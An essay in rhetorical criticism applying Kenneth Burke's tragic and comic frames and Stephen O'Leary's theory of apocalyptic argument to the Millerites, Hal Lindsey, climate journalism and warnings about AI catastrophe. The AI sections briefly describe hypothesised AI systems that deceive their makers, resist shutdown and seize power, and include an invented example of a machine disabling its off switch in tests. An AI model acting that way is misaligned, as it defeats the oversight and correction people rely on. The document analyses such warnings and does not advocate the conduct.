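# Apocalyptic rhetoric theory applied to arguments about AI catastrophe

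## Tragic and comic frames in Kenneth Burke

Apocalyptic rhetoric is the language people use to tell others that the world is about to end. Its basic unit is the apocalyptic argument, which claims that history is heading for a final, world-changing catastrophe whose meaning the speaker can reveal. Prophets have made such arguments for more than two thousand years. In the twentieth century, communication scholars began to study why some of these arguments attract followers while others fail or provoke ridicule. Much of their theory goes back to the American literary critic Kenneth Burke (1897–1993), who described the plots that people impose on history. Stephen O'Leary later built on Burke's work, arguing that every apocalyptic argument must address three topics: evil, time and authority.

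Some AI researchers, company heads and writers now give warnings that resemble these arguments. They say companies are racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Engineers train such systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that a trained system has the goals its makers intended. They argue that a system with the wrong goals and enough ability would have reason to deceive its makers, resist shutdown and gather power. The result could be an AI catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, with no chance to try again. They disagree about how likely this outcome is, how soon it could come, and whether the remedy is more safety research, regulation or a halt.

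A rhetorical critic asks what a speaker's words invite an audience to believe and do, and leaves it to others to judge whether the speaker's claims are true. According to Hill's *"The Human Barnyard" and Kenneth Burke's Philosophy of Technology*, Burke defined rhetoric as the use of language to bring about cooperation among beings who respond to symbols. The invitation need not take the form of an argument. Carrico's *Eye-Crossing from Brooklyn to Manhattan* (2021), a captioned film of Burke reading one of his late poems, quotes the critic Gregory Clark, who says the poem works by leading readers to adopt the poet's attitude. A warning about AI can work the same way, and a reader may finish it with no new facts but a new idea of whom to fear. Close reading can identify such an invitation, but surveys, experiments and events are needed to show whether anyone accepted it.

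### Plots carried over from literature

Burke set out his theory of frames in *Attitudes Toward History* (1937), having arrived at it partly by accident. According to letters in James Comas's *Notes on Kenneth Burke's Attitudes Toward History*, he offered *The New Republic* five articles in August 1936, the first on how thinkers build "symbolic bridges" across conflict. By October he was telling his friend Malcolm Cowley, the magazine's literary editor, about an "unexpected bonanza". He had begun to sort attitudes toward life by literary category, and the categories fitted far better than he had expected. The University of California Press contents list places tragedy and comedy first in the resulting chapter, ahead of humor, the ode, elegy, satire, burlesque, the grotesque and the didactic.

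For Burke, a frame is an attitude toward events that determines whom people blame, how they think events must end and what they should do. Someone who sees a strike or a new machine as a tragedy has already identified a villain and begun to expect a death, though nothing in the situation requires either.

Burke counted both tragedy and comedy as frames of acceptance. Both reconcile an audience to a world with evil in it. He opened the book with a note that the philosopher William James had written at 27, during a depression. The whole note, which Comas reprints, treats resignation to evil as provisional rather than as giving up. One agrees to bear the evil for the present, and so gains the footing for another attempt to improve things. Tragedy and comedy also both warn against pride, which leads to crime in tragedy and to foolishness in comedy.

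### Order, guilt, scapegoat, redemption

The tragic frame presents events as a story in which evil or guilty agents move toward a fated end and a victim suffers for the guilt. Burke developed the theory behind it over several decades and stated it most compactly in *The Rhetoric of Religion* (1961), well after his book on frames. Later critics usually read the two books together.

The sequence starts with order. Every society has rules and ranks, and every rule creates the possibility of breaking it. Nobody can follow every rule or satisfy everyone above and below them, so order produces guilt. Burke used "guilt" broadly to include shame, anxiety and the sense of having fallen short, as well as remorse over a particular act. *Dramatism (communication studies theory)* (Kte'pi, 2025), a reference entry on Burke's wider theory of people as actors in a drama, describes guilt as the foundation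 of emotion and motive.

Burke saw two main ways that people try to get rid of guilt. They can punish themselves, which he called mortification, or they can shift the guilt onto a scapegoat, a person or group made to carry the guilt of a whole community so that removing them seems to cure the evil. In redemption, the community expels or destroys the victim, feels clean, and begins a new order. According to an outline of the theory at Changing Minds, politicians who blame the country's troubles on the media or the other party are also presenting themselves as the redeemer who can lead people out. The relief is temporary, according to the same outline, because the new order has its own rules and ranks, so guilt builds up again and the community needs another victim.

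In 1939 Burke wrote an essay on Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. According to Pauley's *Criticism in Context*, he was responding to reviews of the new unexpurgated translation, and he presented the essay to the Third American Writers' Congress. Burke wanted to know what "medicine" Hitler had mixed, so that Americans could guard against a similar one at home. On Burke's reading, Hitler blamed the Jews for Germany's defeat in 1918, its ruined economy and its parliament of quarreling parties. This gave people who agreed on little else a common enemy, and it let Hitler present the enemy's removal as a national rebirth. It also spared his followers from examining economic causes or their own part in the trouble.

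It is uncertain how far the sequence applies beyond such cases. McGraw Hill's account of dramatism includes a 1992 criticism by the rhetorician Celeste Condit, who objected that Burke treats victimage, the making of scapegoats, as universal across cultures. This is a practical problem because a critic who assumes that every society needs victims will find one in every text. It is safer to require that the text itself name a culprit, place shared guilt on that culprit, and offer the culprit's removal as the cure. An angry warning that names a responsible company meets only the first condition.

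### People as mistaken

The comic frame presents people as mistaken, not evil, and still able to correct their error. It need not be funny. Burke wrote that humane enlightenment could go no further than picturing people "not as vicious, but as mistaken". He added that people are necessarily mistaken, because every insight brings its own blindness. This applies to the critic too. Schraufnagel's *George Meredith and the Comic Spirit in Kenneth Burke's Early Poetry* cites Arnie Madsen's description of the comic attitude as midway between "euphemism" and "debunking", meaning that the critic neither covers up what people have done nor reduces all their motives to greed.

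Burke had several reasons for thinking the comic frame better for public life. The plainest is that it discourages violence. Desilet and Appel (2011), in *Choosing a Rhetoric of the Enemy*, argue that being aware of one's own failings as well as an opponent's moderates aggression. If my opponent is foolish in a way that I am too, I have reason to argue with him but less reason to destroy him. Burke's second reason, which follows from the guilt sequence, is that removing a victim does not correct the original error, so somebody else will make it again. *The Gordian Not* connects this to his distaste for revolution. Burke expected any revolution to replace one system of inequality with another, and he abhorred the apocalyptic rhetoric, with its search for victims, that grows as revolution approaches. He wanted comedy to give people "maximum consciousness", a phrase that the dissertation *Kenneth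 Burke's Comedy of Motives* takes up, so that they could watch themselves while they act.

The other reason is agency, meaning the power a story gives its audience to change the ending. M. Elizabeth Weiser compared museums in two former factory towns, Newark in Ohio and Norrköping in Sweden. The labels in Newark praise the town's great manufacturers and note which ones went bankrupt or moved away, but hardly mention what became of the workers. An exhibition in Norrköping set the city's successes beside its failures, including low pay and botched demolitions, and closed by asking visitors for their own view of the place. In Weiser's reading, the Newark version leaves townspeople able only to mourn the lost greatness or wait for its return. Communities that see industrial change as tragedy and have no sense of themselves as agents, she argues, turn fatalistic and "invent scapegoats and strongmen".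 She extends the point to the populist vote in American elections. The wording of the exhibits clearly shows the contrast between them, but it cannot by itself establish a link to how people vote.

The standard objection to comic framing is that some people deserve blame. Herbert Simons, whom Schraufnagel discusses, called for "warrantable outrage" and held that certain crimes, including Hitler's, are beyond comic treatment. Desilet and Appel concede that comic framing seems to remove the grounds for censuring wrongdoing, and that Burke never explicitly answered this difficulty, though he did censure wrongdoers. They propose using the comic frame as a filter through which outrage must pass. A critic first admits that everyone is prone to dehumanize others, and may then condemn the person who did it. On this view, Hitler was horribly and censurably mistaken, but still human. This answer seems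 right as far as it goes. It lets a speaker condemn an act, demand that it stop and even punish it, and rules out only the claim that the culprit is evil by nature and that getting rid of him is the cure.

Burke's comic frame also has a narrower limit, which comes from its source, the novelist George Meredith's *Essay on Comedy* (1877). Burke read the essay in high school and later told Cowley that it had been his "Bible for a week or two". For Meredith, comedy belongs to a small society whose members meet as equals and share its manners. People have comic perception if they can see the ridiculous side of those they love without loving them less, and accept correction when those people see theirs. Schraufnagel concludes that critics have asked too much of Burke's version, since comedy was never meant to cover the whole of human life. Comic correction works among people who already care what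 the others think of them. It also assumes that they survive their mistakes, which is why people dispute whether it suits an irreversible danger.

### The trouble with the word "comic"

Readers complained about the term "comic" from the start. One early reader of *Attitudes Toward History* called it the most obscure word in the book, thought it useless, and wondered whether Burke himself could define it briefly. The philosopher Sidney Hook wrote in *The Technique of Mystification* (*Partisan Review*, 1937) that the greatest difficulty in reading Burke is finding out what he means. He called the names of the frames "recondite metaphors" and Burke's identification of the comic frame with humanism "arbitrary". His deeper complaint was that Burke treats every perspective as equally valid, then quietly reduces all the others to his own. If so, Burke has given no test for when a situation calls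 for the comic frame rather than another.

Hook had political reasons to be severe. He was a critic of the Soviet Union and found an "undisguised animus" against such critics in the book. Burke replied the following year, in *Kenneth Burke and Sidney Hook* (1938), that Hook had attacked a book that did not exist and had skipped the core of the real one, its analysis of tragedy, comedy and other art forms. Hook answered in *An Exchange* (1938) that this core ended in "the thinnest vagaries".

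Hook was hostile to Burke, but sympathetic critics also support his point about the definition. *Kenneth Burke's Comedy of Motives* praises Burke's comic attitude and finds it constant across his career, but needs half a dozen principles to describe it, including the "purification of war", the "comic discount" and "smiling hypochondriasis". No one could sort texts reliably with that list. The narrow definition, in which people are mistaken and their error can be corrected, leaves out much of Burke's idea, but two readers can apply it to the same speech and check whether they agree.

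### Burke's own apocalypse

Technology frightened Burke, and he did not always write about it comically. He called himself an anti-technologist and lived on a farm without running water or electricity well into the 1960s. Hill traces how the fear grew. In 1931 Burke regarded the worship of technical progress mainly as an absurdity and a fit subject for satire about waste. On the day the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945, he wrote to Cowley that the only logical course now seemed to be to go on tinkering with the thing "until they have blown up the whole damned world".

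Burke based this dread on a theory he called entelechy, a term he adapted from Aristotle. He held that people who have a vocabulary or a technique feel driven to follow its implications as far as they go, whatever the harm. A chemist who can make a poison wants to make the purest one, and a state with a bomb wants to perfect it. Burke defined humans in part as "rotten with perfection", and he expected technology to reach its own perfection in nuclear war or the total pollution of the planet. *The Uses of Compulsion* (Nicotra, 2017) collects his most fatalistic passages. Burke wrote that the technological drive had become a cycle beyond our power to reform, and that mankind "has a tiger by the tail". He thought that if nuclear war did not come, it would probably be because patchwork alliances had got in one another's way. His preferred remedy was satire. In "Towards Helhaven", he solemnly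 recommended that people who had polluted a lake pollute it ten times as much and turn the result into fuel or poison. Even so, Nicotra judges that Burke never found a satisfactory answer.

Burke defended the comic frame, but he also wrote apocalyptically, and at length, about technology. That writing is only partly tragic. It presents the ending as nearly fated and gives readers little agency, but it has hardly any villains, because Burke attributes the technological compulsion to the whole species, including himself. He took notes on pollution compulsively and hated doing it. Blame, ending and agency can vary separately, so a critic who labels a whole text "tragic" because of one of them will misread writers like Burke.

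### One warning, written twice

The following warning is invented, as is the company in it. Both versions report the same test result, foresee the same deaths and make the same demand. This is the tragic one:

> The masters of Meridian know exactly what they are making. They caught the machine disabling its off switch in their own tests, and they pressed on because they want to be gods. The next machine will escape their control, as it was always going to, and kill us all. The training must stop. We must drive these men out of their laboratories and make them answer for all of us who looked away.

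And the comic one:

> The people who run Meridian have talked themselves into a mistake that most of us would have made in their place. Their own tests caught the machine disabling its off switch, and although they could not explain the fault, they assumed they could patch it later. If they train the next machine, it will escape their control and kill us all. The training must stop. Meridian can stop on Monday, its rivals can do the same, and those of us who enjoy the product can press our governments to hold them all to it.

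| | Words in the tragic version | Words in the comic version |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | "masters", "know exactly", "want to be gods" | "talked themselves into a mistake", "most of us would have made it" |
| Ending | "as it was always going to" | "If they train the next machine" |
| Agency | "Drive these men out", "let them answer for all of us" | "can call a halt on Monday", "can match it", "can press our governments" |

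The comic version states just as flatly that the next machine would kill everyone, but its "if" makes the ending a choice rather than fate. The tragic version does give its readers something to do, which is to punish someone, but the line about fate leaves it unclear whether that would save them. Its last clause completes the guilt sequence, in which the readers share the guilt for looking away and Meridian's managers become their scapegoats.

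Burke's theory predicts that the tragic version will unite people who already distrust Meridian and leave its engineers little choice but to fight back, while the comic version will give those engineers a way to agree without confessing to wickedness. The comic version also carries a risk that the tragic one does not, because calling the managers' conduct a mistake makes a claim about what they knew. If they understood the test result and lied about it, the comic version is wrong, and readers who know about the lie will take it for an excuse.

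## The Millerites and Hal Lindsey: evil, time and authority in religious prophecy

Burke's frames describe whom a story blames and how it must end, but they don't explain why thousands of ordinary people come to believe that history is about to end, in some cases on a specific day. Stephen O'Leary, who taught communication at the University of Southern California, offered an explanation in *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994). He developed it mainly by studying two American movements. The Millerites expected Christ to return in the early 1840s. Hal Lindsey, more than a century later, matched biblical prophecies to Cold War news and sold millions of books.

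O'Leary asked readers to take seriously the possibility "that people are actually persuaded by apocalyptic arguments", a line the literary scholar James Berger quotes in *Ends and Means*, a review of the book. The idea is less obvious than it looks, because many contemporaries thought the Millerites were fanatics and the dupes of fraudulent leaders. According to Land (1994), in *The Historians and the Millerites*, that image shaped almost everything historians wrote about them afterward. Social scientists tended to look for a cause behind the belief. John J. Reilly (2001), in *The Long View*, lists class conflict, delayed reactions to disaster, the strain of modernization and various kinds of mass pathology. No single cause fits every movement, so O'Leary studied the way of talking that the movements share.

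A critic can ignore believers' reasons if their belief is only a symptom, but if they reached it by argument, the critic has to find out what they already accepted, what the speaker added, and why the conclusion seemed to follow. The second approach suits the Millerites because they were so unremarkable. The historian Paul Boyer told PBS that it is very hard to find differences between them and other Americans.

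### What an audience needs to hear

O'Leary called evil, time and authority "topics", a term in rhetoric for matters that speakers have to address because their audiences will raise them anyway.

A theodicy explains why people suffer if God is good and all-powerful. The apocalyptic theodicy is that God allows evil for a limited period, and that the final judgment will justify all the suffering that came before it. Believers can then ask how long evil will last instead of why it exists. An apocalyptic argument thus gets rid of evil by setting a date for its end, rather than through a victim as in Burke's guilt sequence. It also implies that laws and sermons cannot cure evil, because only God can remove it.

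The second topic, time, concerns how predicting the end changes people's view of the present. People always live in the middle of history and, like someone partway through a story, cannot tell which events matter. Once they think they know the ending, they can place each war or revival in the sequence leading to it. Boyer, interviewed for Frontline's *The Resiliency of Apocalyptic Belief*, says that prophecy gives history meaning and drama, and that people need beginnings and endings.

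The prophecy also gave believers work to do. *Foundations of the Seventh-day Adventist Message and Mission* finds that motives drawn from the approaching end overwhelmingly dominate Millerite literature. The Millerites expected a great wave of preaching in the last days, so believers who handed out tracts about the prophecy were also helping to fulfill it. In Reilly's account of O'Leary, they were enacting the apocalypse as well as announcing it. They could then count every new convert as a further sign that the end was near.

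Authority is the audience's reason for believing a particular speaker's prediction of the end. Christian prophets usually appeal to scripture, but two interpreters can get different dates from the same verse. An interpreter can offer a calculation that readers can check without his help, or he can rely on charisma, the sociologist Max Weber's term for the hold that a seemingly extraordinary person has over followers. Charisma is harder to check because the evidence is the speaker himself.

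Reilly illustrates the three topics with the earliest Christians. They believed that the evil they faced was the devil's malice, acting through the Roman Empire, and that the time of relief was very near. Their authority was the direct word of the apostles' generation, and later the texts that recorded it.

O'Leary took the tragic and comic frames from Burke but emphasized the ending more than blame. As Berger summarizes him, the end is final in a tragic apocalypse, while in a comic one no end has to be final and renewal is always possible. The two frames correspond roughly to two Protestant views of the millennium, the thousand years of peace foretold in the Book of Revelation. Premillennialists believe that Christ will return before the millennium, and postmillennialists that he will return after it. According to Taylor's *Origins of Millerite Separatism*, premillennialists such as Miller's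 friend Hendryx thought that only Christ's return could begin the millennium, whereas postmillennialists gave human beings a central part in bringing it about.

### William Miller's sum

The Second Great Awakening, the religious revival of the early nineteenth century, was mostly postmillennial at first. Its converts campaigned against slavery and alcohol because they believed they were preparing the world for Christ. After years of mass rallies, some of these campaigns had achieved little. O'Leary found that Miller's prophecies were most popular among people who had worked in these campaigns. These reformers had at first blamed America's evils on ignorance and apathy, which a campaign can correct. In a passage that Berger quotes, O'Leary says they had come to see those evils as systemic and rooted partly "in the nature of the cosmos". Miller offered them an account of evil that explained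 why the campaigns had failed.

Miller was a Baptist farmer in upstate New York who had taught himself to interpret the Bible. According to the book *Apocalyptic Anxiety*, he noted in 1818 that the world's "present state would be wound up" in about 25 years, and he wrote out his full reasoning four years later. He was reluctant to go public and began preaching only in 1831. His contemporaries saw him more as a humble logician than as an inspired prophet.

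Boyer calls Miller's whole system elaborate and circuitous, but the sum at its center is short. The Book of Daniel speaks of 2,300 days that must pass before the cleansing of the sanctuary. Miller read each day as a year, and the cleansing as Christ's return to purify the earth. He began the count at the Persian order to rebuild Jerusalem after the Babylonian captivity, which he dated to 457 BC. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gives 1843. (The calendar has no year zero, so 2,300 full years run on into 1844, which gave his followers some room when 1843 ended quietly.)

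Anyone with a Bible and a pencil could follow this calculation. They could also challenge it by asking why a day should mean a year, or why the count should start from that order and not another. A reader who found that the calculation held up against such objections had his own reason to believe it and no longer depended on Miller's word. Miller had little charisma, and much of his authority came from readers who tested his method for themselves. This is probably what O'Leary's theory explains best about the movement.

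Miller's followers published nearly 50 papers and some five million pieces of literature in the early 1840s, one piece for every four people in the country, according to BackStory's history program *Apocalypse Now & Then*. The program puts the number of adherents at around 100,000, while the National Humanities Center says as many as 50,000. Millerites mostly stayed in their existing churches at first, so the movement had no membership roll against which to check these estimates.

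Miller and his colleagues also invited criticism and answered it in print. Their prominent critics included Horace Greeley, editor of the *New-York Tribune*, who published an extra edition on March 2, 1843, to refute Miller's calculations. Greeley wanted to calm what he regarded as a frenzy, but he evidently thought that readers had reached their belief through reasoning and might be argued out of it.

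It is harder to say how deeply they held this belief. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, points out that reports of Millerites abandoning their businesses are few and mostly anecdotal. The Millerites worked hard to persuade people, with five million tracts, but we can't tell from that number how many readers would have risked a farm on the prophecy.

### October 22, 1844

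After Miller's first expectations failed, believers within the movement, rather than Miller himself, settled on October 22, 1844 as the final date. The day passed, and Americans came to call it the Great Disappointment.

The core of the movement decided that the date and the method behind it were right, but that they had been wrong about the event. They now believed that something had happened in heaven that day to prepare the way for Christ's return at some later time. Unlike the original prediction, nobody could check this claim. Many who accepted it founded the Adventist movement, from which the Seventh-day Adventist Church emerged during the Civil War. Other Millerites devoted themselves to the campaign against slavery.

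O'Leary concluded that the fiasco discredited date-setting for a long time, so that only the most marginal preachers dared to predict a specific day in the near future. But premillennialism survived, and Reilly adds that its pessimism helped persuade evangelicals after the Civil War to stay out of politics as far as they could.

### Reformers who kept working

Kevin Burton's *Apocalyptic Abolitionism* (2026) argues that belief in an imminent judgment made Millerites more committed to abolishing slavery. Burton compiled a database of nearly 2,000 biographies and tracked each person's religious ties and activism over time. The Millerites he found were among the most committed abolitionists in the country. O'Leary's account would lead one to expect the opposite, because it holds that people turned to Miller when they lost faith in reform, and campaigning to repair a world with a year left makes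 little sense.

One of his examples is Melissa Botsford of Meriden, Connecticut, who left her Methodist church in March 1844 because it supported slavery. Others petitioned Congress for the North to leave the Union or helped found the antislavery Liberty Party. Longley (2026), in a *Book Review* of Burton's study, explains that these believers expected Christ to come soon and thought he would want to find his followers fighting slavery with all they had. They believed they could still choose which side they would be on when history ended, even though they could not change the date.

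Burton's findings do not refute O'Leary's claim about recruitment, because people could lose hope that reform would cure the nation, accept Miller's date, and still work for the cause as a duty. But the findings count heavily against the idea that belief in a fated ending makes people passive. In a review of *Apocalyptic Abolitionism*, the historian Christopher B. Bean reports that Burton considers the sharp contrast between gloomy, disengaged premillennialists and cheerful, active postmillennialists largely a twentieth-century creation. If Burton is right, O'Leary matched Burke's frames to a division that the Millerites would hardly have recognized.

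Burton's work warrants some caution because he teaches at a Seventh-day Adventist seminary and, as Longley notes, regards his subjects warmly. A database like this may also overrepresent activists, because people who sign petitions and disrupt church services leave more records than people who pray at home. People who expected judgment also did not all draw the same lesson from it. According to Bean, Black abolitionists who warned white America of God's wrath in the 1820s also encouraged enslaved people to wait patiently for God to free them.

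The prophecy made it easier for opponents to dismiss the Millerites as insane. Defenders of slavery linked abolitionism with Millerism so that each would make the other look deranged. Adventists faced arrest, confinement in asylums and mob violence, but the predicted date was only part of the reason. Black and white Adventists met together, washed one another's feet and exchanged the holy kiss, and newspapers inflamed the public with stories about race mixing. Many of the people who attacked them would probably have done so even if Miller had never predicted a date from the Book of Daniel.

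### Hal Lindsey's forty years or so

Lindsey published *The Late Great Planet Earth*, written with C. C. Carlson, in 1970. It has sold more than ten million copies, according to PBS, and his other prophecy books have sold about ten million more. He wrote for readers who already had reason to think the world could end. Christian History Institute's *Recent Premillennialism* describes a time when nuclear weapons had left no place safe and evangelicals saw the Cold War as a struggle between freedom and slavery. The founding of Israel in 1948 mattered even more to them, because evangelicals had been predicting the Jews' return for over a century.

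Miller believed that prophecy had been unfolding throughout history, so he could count forward from an ancient decree. Lindsey was a dispensationalist. Dispensationalists believe that God's timetable stopped when the Jews rejected Jesus as the Messiah, and Lindsey thought it started again in 1948, when Israel was founded. Jesus had said that "this generation" would see everything fulfilled. Lindsey took this to mean the generation alive in 1948 and gave a biblical generation about 40 years. That made 1988 a reasonable date for the rapture, when Christ would lift believers up to heaven. Seven years of tribulation would follow, and then the Second Coming.

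This argument is much more flexible than Miller's. "About" 40 years can become 45. If a generation means everyone alive in 1948, its youngest members could still be living in the middle of the twenty-first century. Reilly reports that O'Leary thought Lindsey's logic much weaker than Miller's, even if one accepts both men's premises. Unlike Miller, Lindsey never answered his critics in print. Yet the revival Lindsey led was still active after 30 years, while Millerism collapsed within little more than a decade.

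Vagueness was one reason for this, since a prophecy with no firm date can't be disproved when a particular day passes. It can also be reused. A book from 1974 that tied Armageddon to Middle Eastern oil had sold three-quarters of a million copies when its publisher reissued it for the Gulf War. But the two cases differ in too many other ways for us to tell how much the loose dating mattered. Evangelicals had gained cultural acceptance and some political power by Lindsey's time. He also had an industry behind him. Boyer told PBS that a successful prophecy book could lead to videotapes, films, bumper stickers and even wristwatches. Some buyers presumably enjoyed these products without expecting the world to end.

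The comparison shows that anyone who predicts a catastrophe, including those who now put years on their forecasts about AI, must choose how firmly to date it. A firm date lets an audience check the reasoning and gives people a reason to act immediately, but the speaker may lose all authority if the date passes and nothing happens. Keeping the date loose protects the speaker and gives critics less to test.

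Preachers still set exact dates for the end of the world long after Miller's prediction failed in 1844. The radio evangelist Harold Camping predicted it for 2011, and the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Days of Disappointment* explains his method. Camping dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC. God had given Noah seven days' warning, and Camping took each day to also mean a thousand years, which put the end seven thousand years after the flood, in 2011. The essay cites O'Leary for the view that such reasoning has a logic even when it is hard to follow. Camping's calculation does have one, but his prediction failed publicly, as Miller's had.

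### When a movement changes its frame

O'Leary also argued that people drift toward the tragic frame when reform fails, because they lose confidence that they can correct the world's errors. He called the crisis behind Millerism "a breakdown of the comic frame". In his account, a movement that gains access to power drifts toward comedy as its members discover that they might change things after all.

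His example of the second is the Christian Right. In the 1970s its prophecy writers treated the Soviet Union as the great enemy, but also came to see the United States as a kind of Babylon that deserved destruction. Then Ronald Reagan won the presidency with evangelical support. People who had been waiting for a doomed society to end now had a chance to govern it, and needed a reason to do so.

In his later books, Lindsey held out the hope that conservatives could keep America out of the Antichrist's hands until the rapture, if they all helped. This gave readers more to do but did not change the ending he predicted, so Reilly reads it as a call to become tragic heroes making a last stand. The televangelist Pat Robertson went much further when he ran for president. He stopped predicting doom and spoke of the future with the optimism of an early postmillennial preacher. Reporters remained as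 suspicious of him as before, and some of his supporters suspected him of retreating from his belief in doomsday. Audiences remember what a speaker said earlier, so a prophet who changes frame may lose believers without winning over anyone else.

The order of events fits O'Leary's claim, since the optimism followed the power. But a candidate has an obvious motive to sound hopeful whatever he believes, and not everyone in the movement became more moderate. Berger describes outsiders becoming insiders while the most hard-line apocalypticists moved to the margins, among the militias and the Branch Davidians, the sect that fought federal agents at Waco in 1993. An observer who looked only at the leaders would see a movement growing more moderate and miss that it had also split.

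The Millerites also changed in a way that neither claim covers. According to Longley, some of them accepted after 1844 that they knew no more than anyone else about when Christ would return, and they began to think long term. Millerites in the Liberty Party followed it into the more pragmatic Free Soil Party and then into the Republican Party. They had no power when this change began. The failure of the date itself seems to have pushed them toward patient politics, while it led others to believe in an invisible event in heaven.

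O'Leary ended his book by recommending the comic frame. He thought that people would go on imagining the end of the world, so they should avoid fatalism and treat disaster as something they can put off by their own efforts. Reilly sees some merit in this but objects that it can make the danger sound milder than it is, since earlier persecutions have killed real people even if the last one, described in Revelation, never comes.

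### Berger's objections

Berger admired O'Leary's history but thought his theory left out most of what the history showed. O'Leary had described failed reform campaigns, fear of nuclear war and the upheavals of the 1960s, but declined to treat such things as causes.

O'Leary's reason was a problem with how many scholars explained apocalyptic movements. They said that disaster produces anomie, the condition of people whose social order no longer makes sense to them, and that anomie produces prophets. O'Leary asked what they meant by a disaster. If it is an event that people's existing beliefs cannot explain, then saying that disaster causes a breakdown of meaning only repeats the definition. And since every set of beliefs meets some event it cannot explain, anomie exists everywhere, so it cannot explain why a movement arose in New York in the 1840s and not in some other place or decade.

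Berger accepts that anomie does not automatically produce apocalyptic belief. He replies that many people meet inexplicable events without inventing a final one that shatters everything. Jewish communities, for example, have often absorbed terrible disasters into their existing story about themselves when their institutions or symbols remained intact. A critic therefore needs to know what had happened to a community's institutions as well as what a prophet said to it. Berger also finds O'Leary's diagnosis of Millerism unhelpful, because calling the crisis a breakdown of the comic frame gives a literary name to something he sees as expressly economic and political.

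O'Leary's logical point holds only if one defines disaster by its effect on meaning. A historian can define it by other measures, such as bank failures after the panic of 1837 or votes lost in Congress, and then ask whether Millerism grew fastest where these were worst. There is evidence that such conditions mattered. Benjamin Baker (2023), in *The Year of Jubilee is Come*, studied Black Millerites, whom historians had almost completely ignored. Slavery and segregation had shaped their lives before any preacher spoke of either, and Baker concluded that they joined because American politics and American churches had failed them.

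But hard conditions do not determine how people respond to them. Barkun's *Crucible of the Millennium* (1986) examined the part of upstate New York where Millerism was strongest. In the same decade, the district also held followers of Robert Owen, Charles Fourier and other founders of utopian communities, who responded to a sinful society by leaving it to build a better one rather than waiting for the world to end. Something other than the conditions has to account for the difference, and the arguments each group heard are a good candidate. So Berger seems right that O'Leary gave social causes too little weight, and O'Leary seems right that they cannot replace the study of persuasion.

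Berger's other main objection is that O'Leary neglects desire. Berger quotes a passage in which Miller sees the clouds burst and the great white throne appear, and cries repeatedly that Christ is coming. O'Leary noticed that the intensity of such writing "verges on the orgasmic", but discussed it as charismatic excitement. Berger thinks this misses the main point, which is that Miller longs for the end. He argues that a theory of apocalypse should explain why anyone would enjoy imagining universal catastrophe, or hate the world enough to want it gone. Christopher Douglas (2021), in *Revenge Is a Genre Best Served Old*, finds a less mysterious version of this wish in the literature of the Christian Right. There the apocalypse explains suffering, as O'Leary said, but it also promises believers revenge on their enemies and proof that they were right.

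This objection is the more damaging of the two because it concerns the theory's own subject. O'Leary's three topics cover what a listener needs in order to find an apocalyptic argument believable, but they explain much less about why a listener might hope it is true. Someone who looks forward to vindication will judge weak evidence generously, and an outsider who senses that longing may distrust the speaker even when the evidence is good. Berger's remedy is the psychoanalytic idea of trauma, in which a society denies past catastrophes and then keeps reliving them in disguise. This idea may help explain particular texts, but it would be even harder to test than anomie, because a critic can count both the presence and the absence of a memory as signs of trauma.

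O'Leary gave emotion a larger place when he applied the theory outside religion. In 1990 Iben Browning predicted a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, for early December. The forecast caused widespread panic in the Midwest, but the earthquake never came. In a 1997 article, O'Leary argued that the debate over this forecast followed patterns of reasoning found in religious apocalyptic, and that both kinds of prediction depend for their effect on anxiety, hope, fear and excitement about what is coming. He was disputing the sociologist Daniel Bell, who had drawn a firm line between prophecy and prediction. Browning frightened people with only a date and a claim to expert knowledge, without interpreting scripture or blaming the earthquake on an evil figure such as the Antichrist.

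## Global warming coverage: the theory applied to a scientific warning

Global warming is a harder case for O'Leary's theory than Browning's failed earthquake forecast, because the warnings came from a whole scientific field and the planet did get warmer. In 2009 Christina Foust and William O'Shannon Murphy, communication scholars at the University of Denver, used the theory to study how American newspapers and magazines reported those warnings. They suspected that journalists were presenting them as prophecy, and that this helped explain why some readers felt fatalistic about global warming.

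### A decade of articles about catastrophe

Foust and Murphy collected articles from 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, to 2007. Each article had to mention global warming or climate change in its headline or opening paragraphs and contain the word "catastrophe" somewhere. Their sample had 55 articles from *The New York Times*, 32 from *The Washington Post*, 10 from *Time* and its sister titles and 8 from *USA Today*.

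The 105 articles were chosen because they contained the word "catastrophe," so they can't show how common writing about catastrophe was. Foust and Murphy acknowledged this problem and left everyday reporting to other researchers. They could still compare how writers who all described a possible catastrophe treated the reader's power to prevent it.

Foust and Murphy called a text apocalyptic if it told a linear story leading to a catastrophic end more or less outside human control. In these stories, scientists often acted as prophets, interpreting thinner Arctic ice or butterflies in new habitats as signs that most people overlooked. Foust and Murphy followed O'Leary in sorting the stories into tragic and comic versions. Even the comic version gives people only a limited choice, because some of the damage will happen whatever they do.

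Much of the difference was in the wording. "Could" leaves more room for people to act than "will" does. The chemist James Lovelock told the *Times* that after a rise of 14 degrees most life "will have to move up to the Arctic basin". Some writers made the end feel closer by leaving the time scale unclear, so readers might picture a century of warming as something like one bad summer. Others compared warming to a mass extinction 250 million years ago, or to the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, and left readers to infer the ending. The most tragic passages were about feedback loops, in which warming sets off changes that cause further warming. One columnist wrote that once the planet was hot enough for the West Antarctic ice sheet to start disintegrating, stopping it might be impossible.

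In the comic passages, people still had decisions to make. The climate scientist Gerald Meehl told the *Post* that a sharp cut in greenhouse gases could prevent the worst, and that "it does make a difference what we do". Other articles described damage spread over 93 years or named the coasts at risk, which presented the danger as one readers could prepare for. Many articles mixed the two versions, sometimes in a single sentence, as in the claim that if temperatures pass a certain point, the ice will melt. The comic warning about Meridian's machine had the same if-then form.

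The tragic articles presented the ending as fated and gave people little agency, but they had hardly any villains. Foust and Murphy objected that a phrase like "rise in temperatures" leaves out the people who burned the fuel, and readers who can't see who caused a problem will find it hard to see who could fix it. Schwarze, another scholar of environmental rhetoric, had argued that writers should sometimes divide the world into heroes and villains, because talk of consensus can hide real harm. Foust and Murphy disagreed in the case of warming, because they thought almost every part of society would have to change and a story with villains would drive away people whose help was needed.

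They therefore advised journalists and campaigners to connect warming to something skeptics already care about, such as dependence on foreign oil, and to avoid ultimatums that give the public ten years to act or face an apocalypse. They also recommended beginning the story with what people do, and linking small steps such as changing light bulbs to collective ones such as public transport. They added that the comic frame is risky too, because people can use it as an excuse to keep things as they are.

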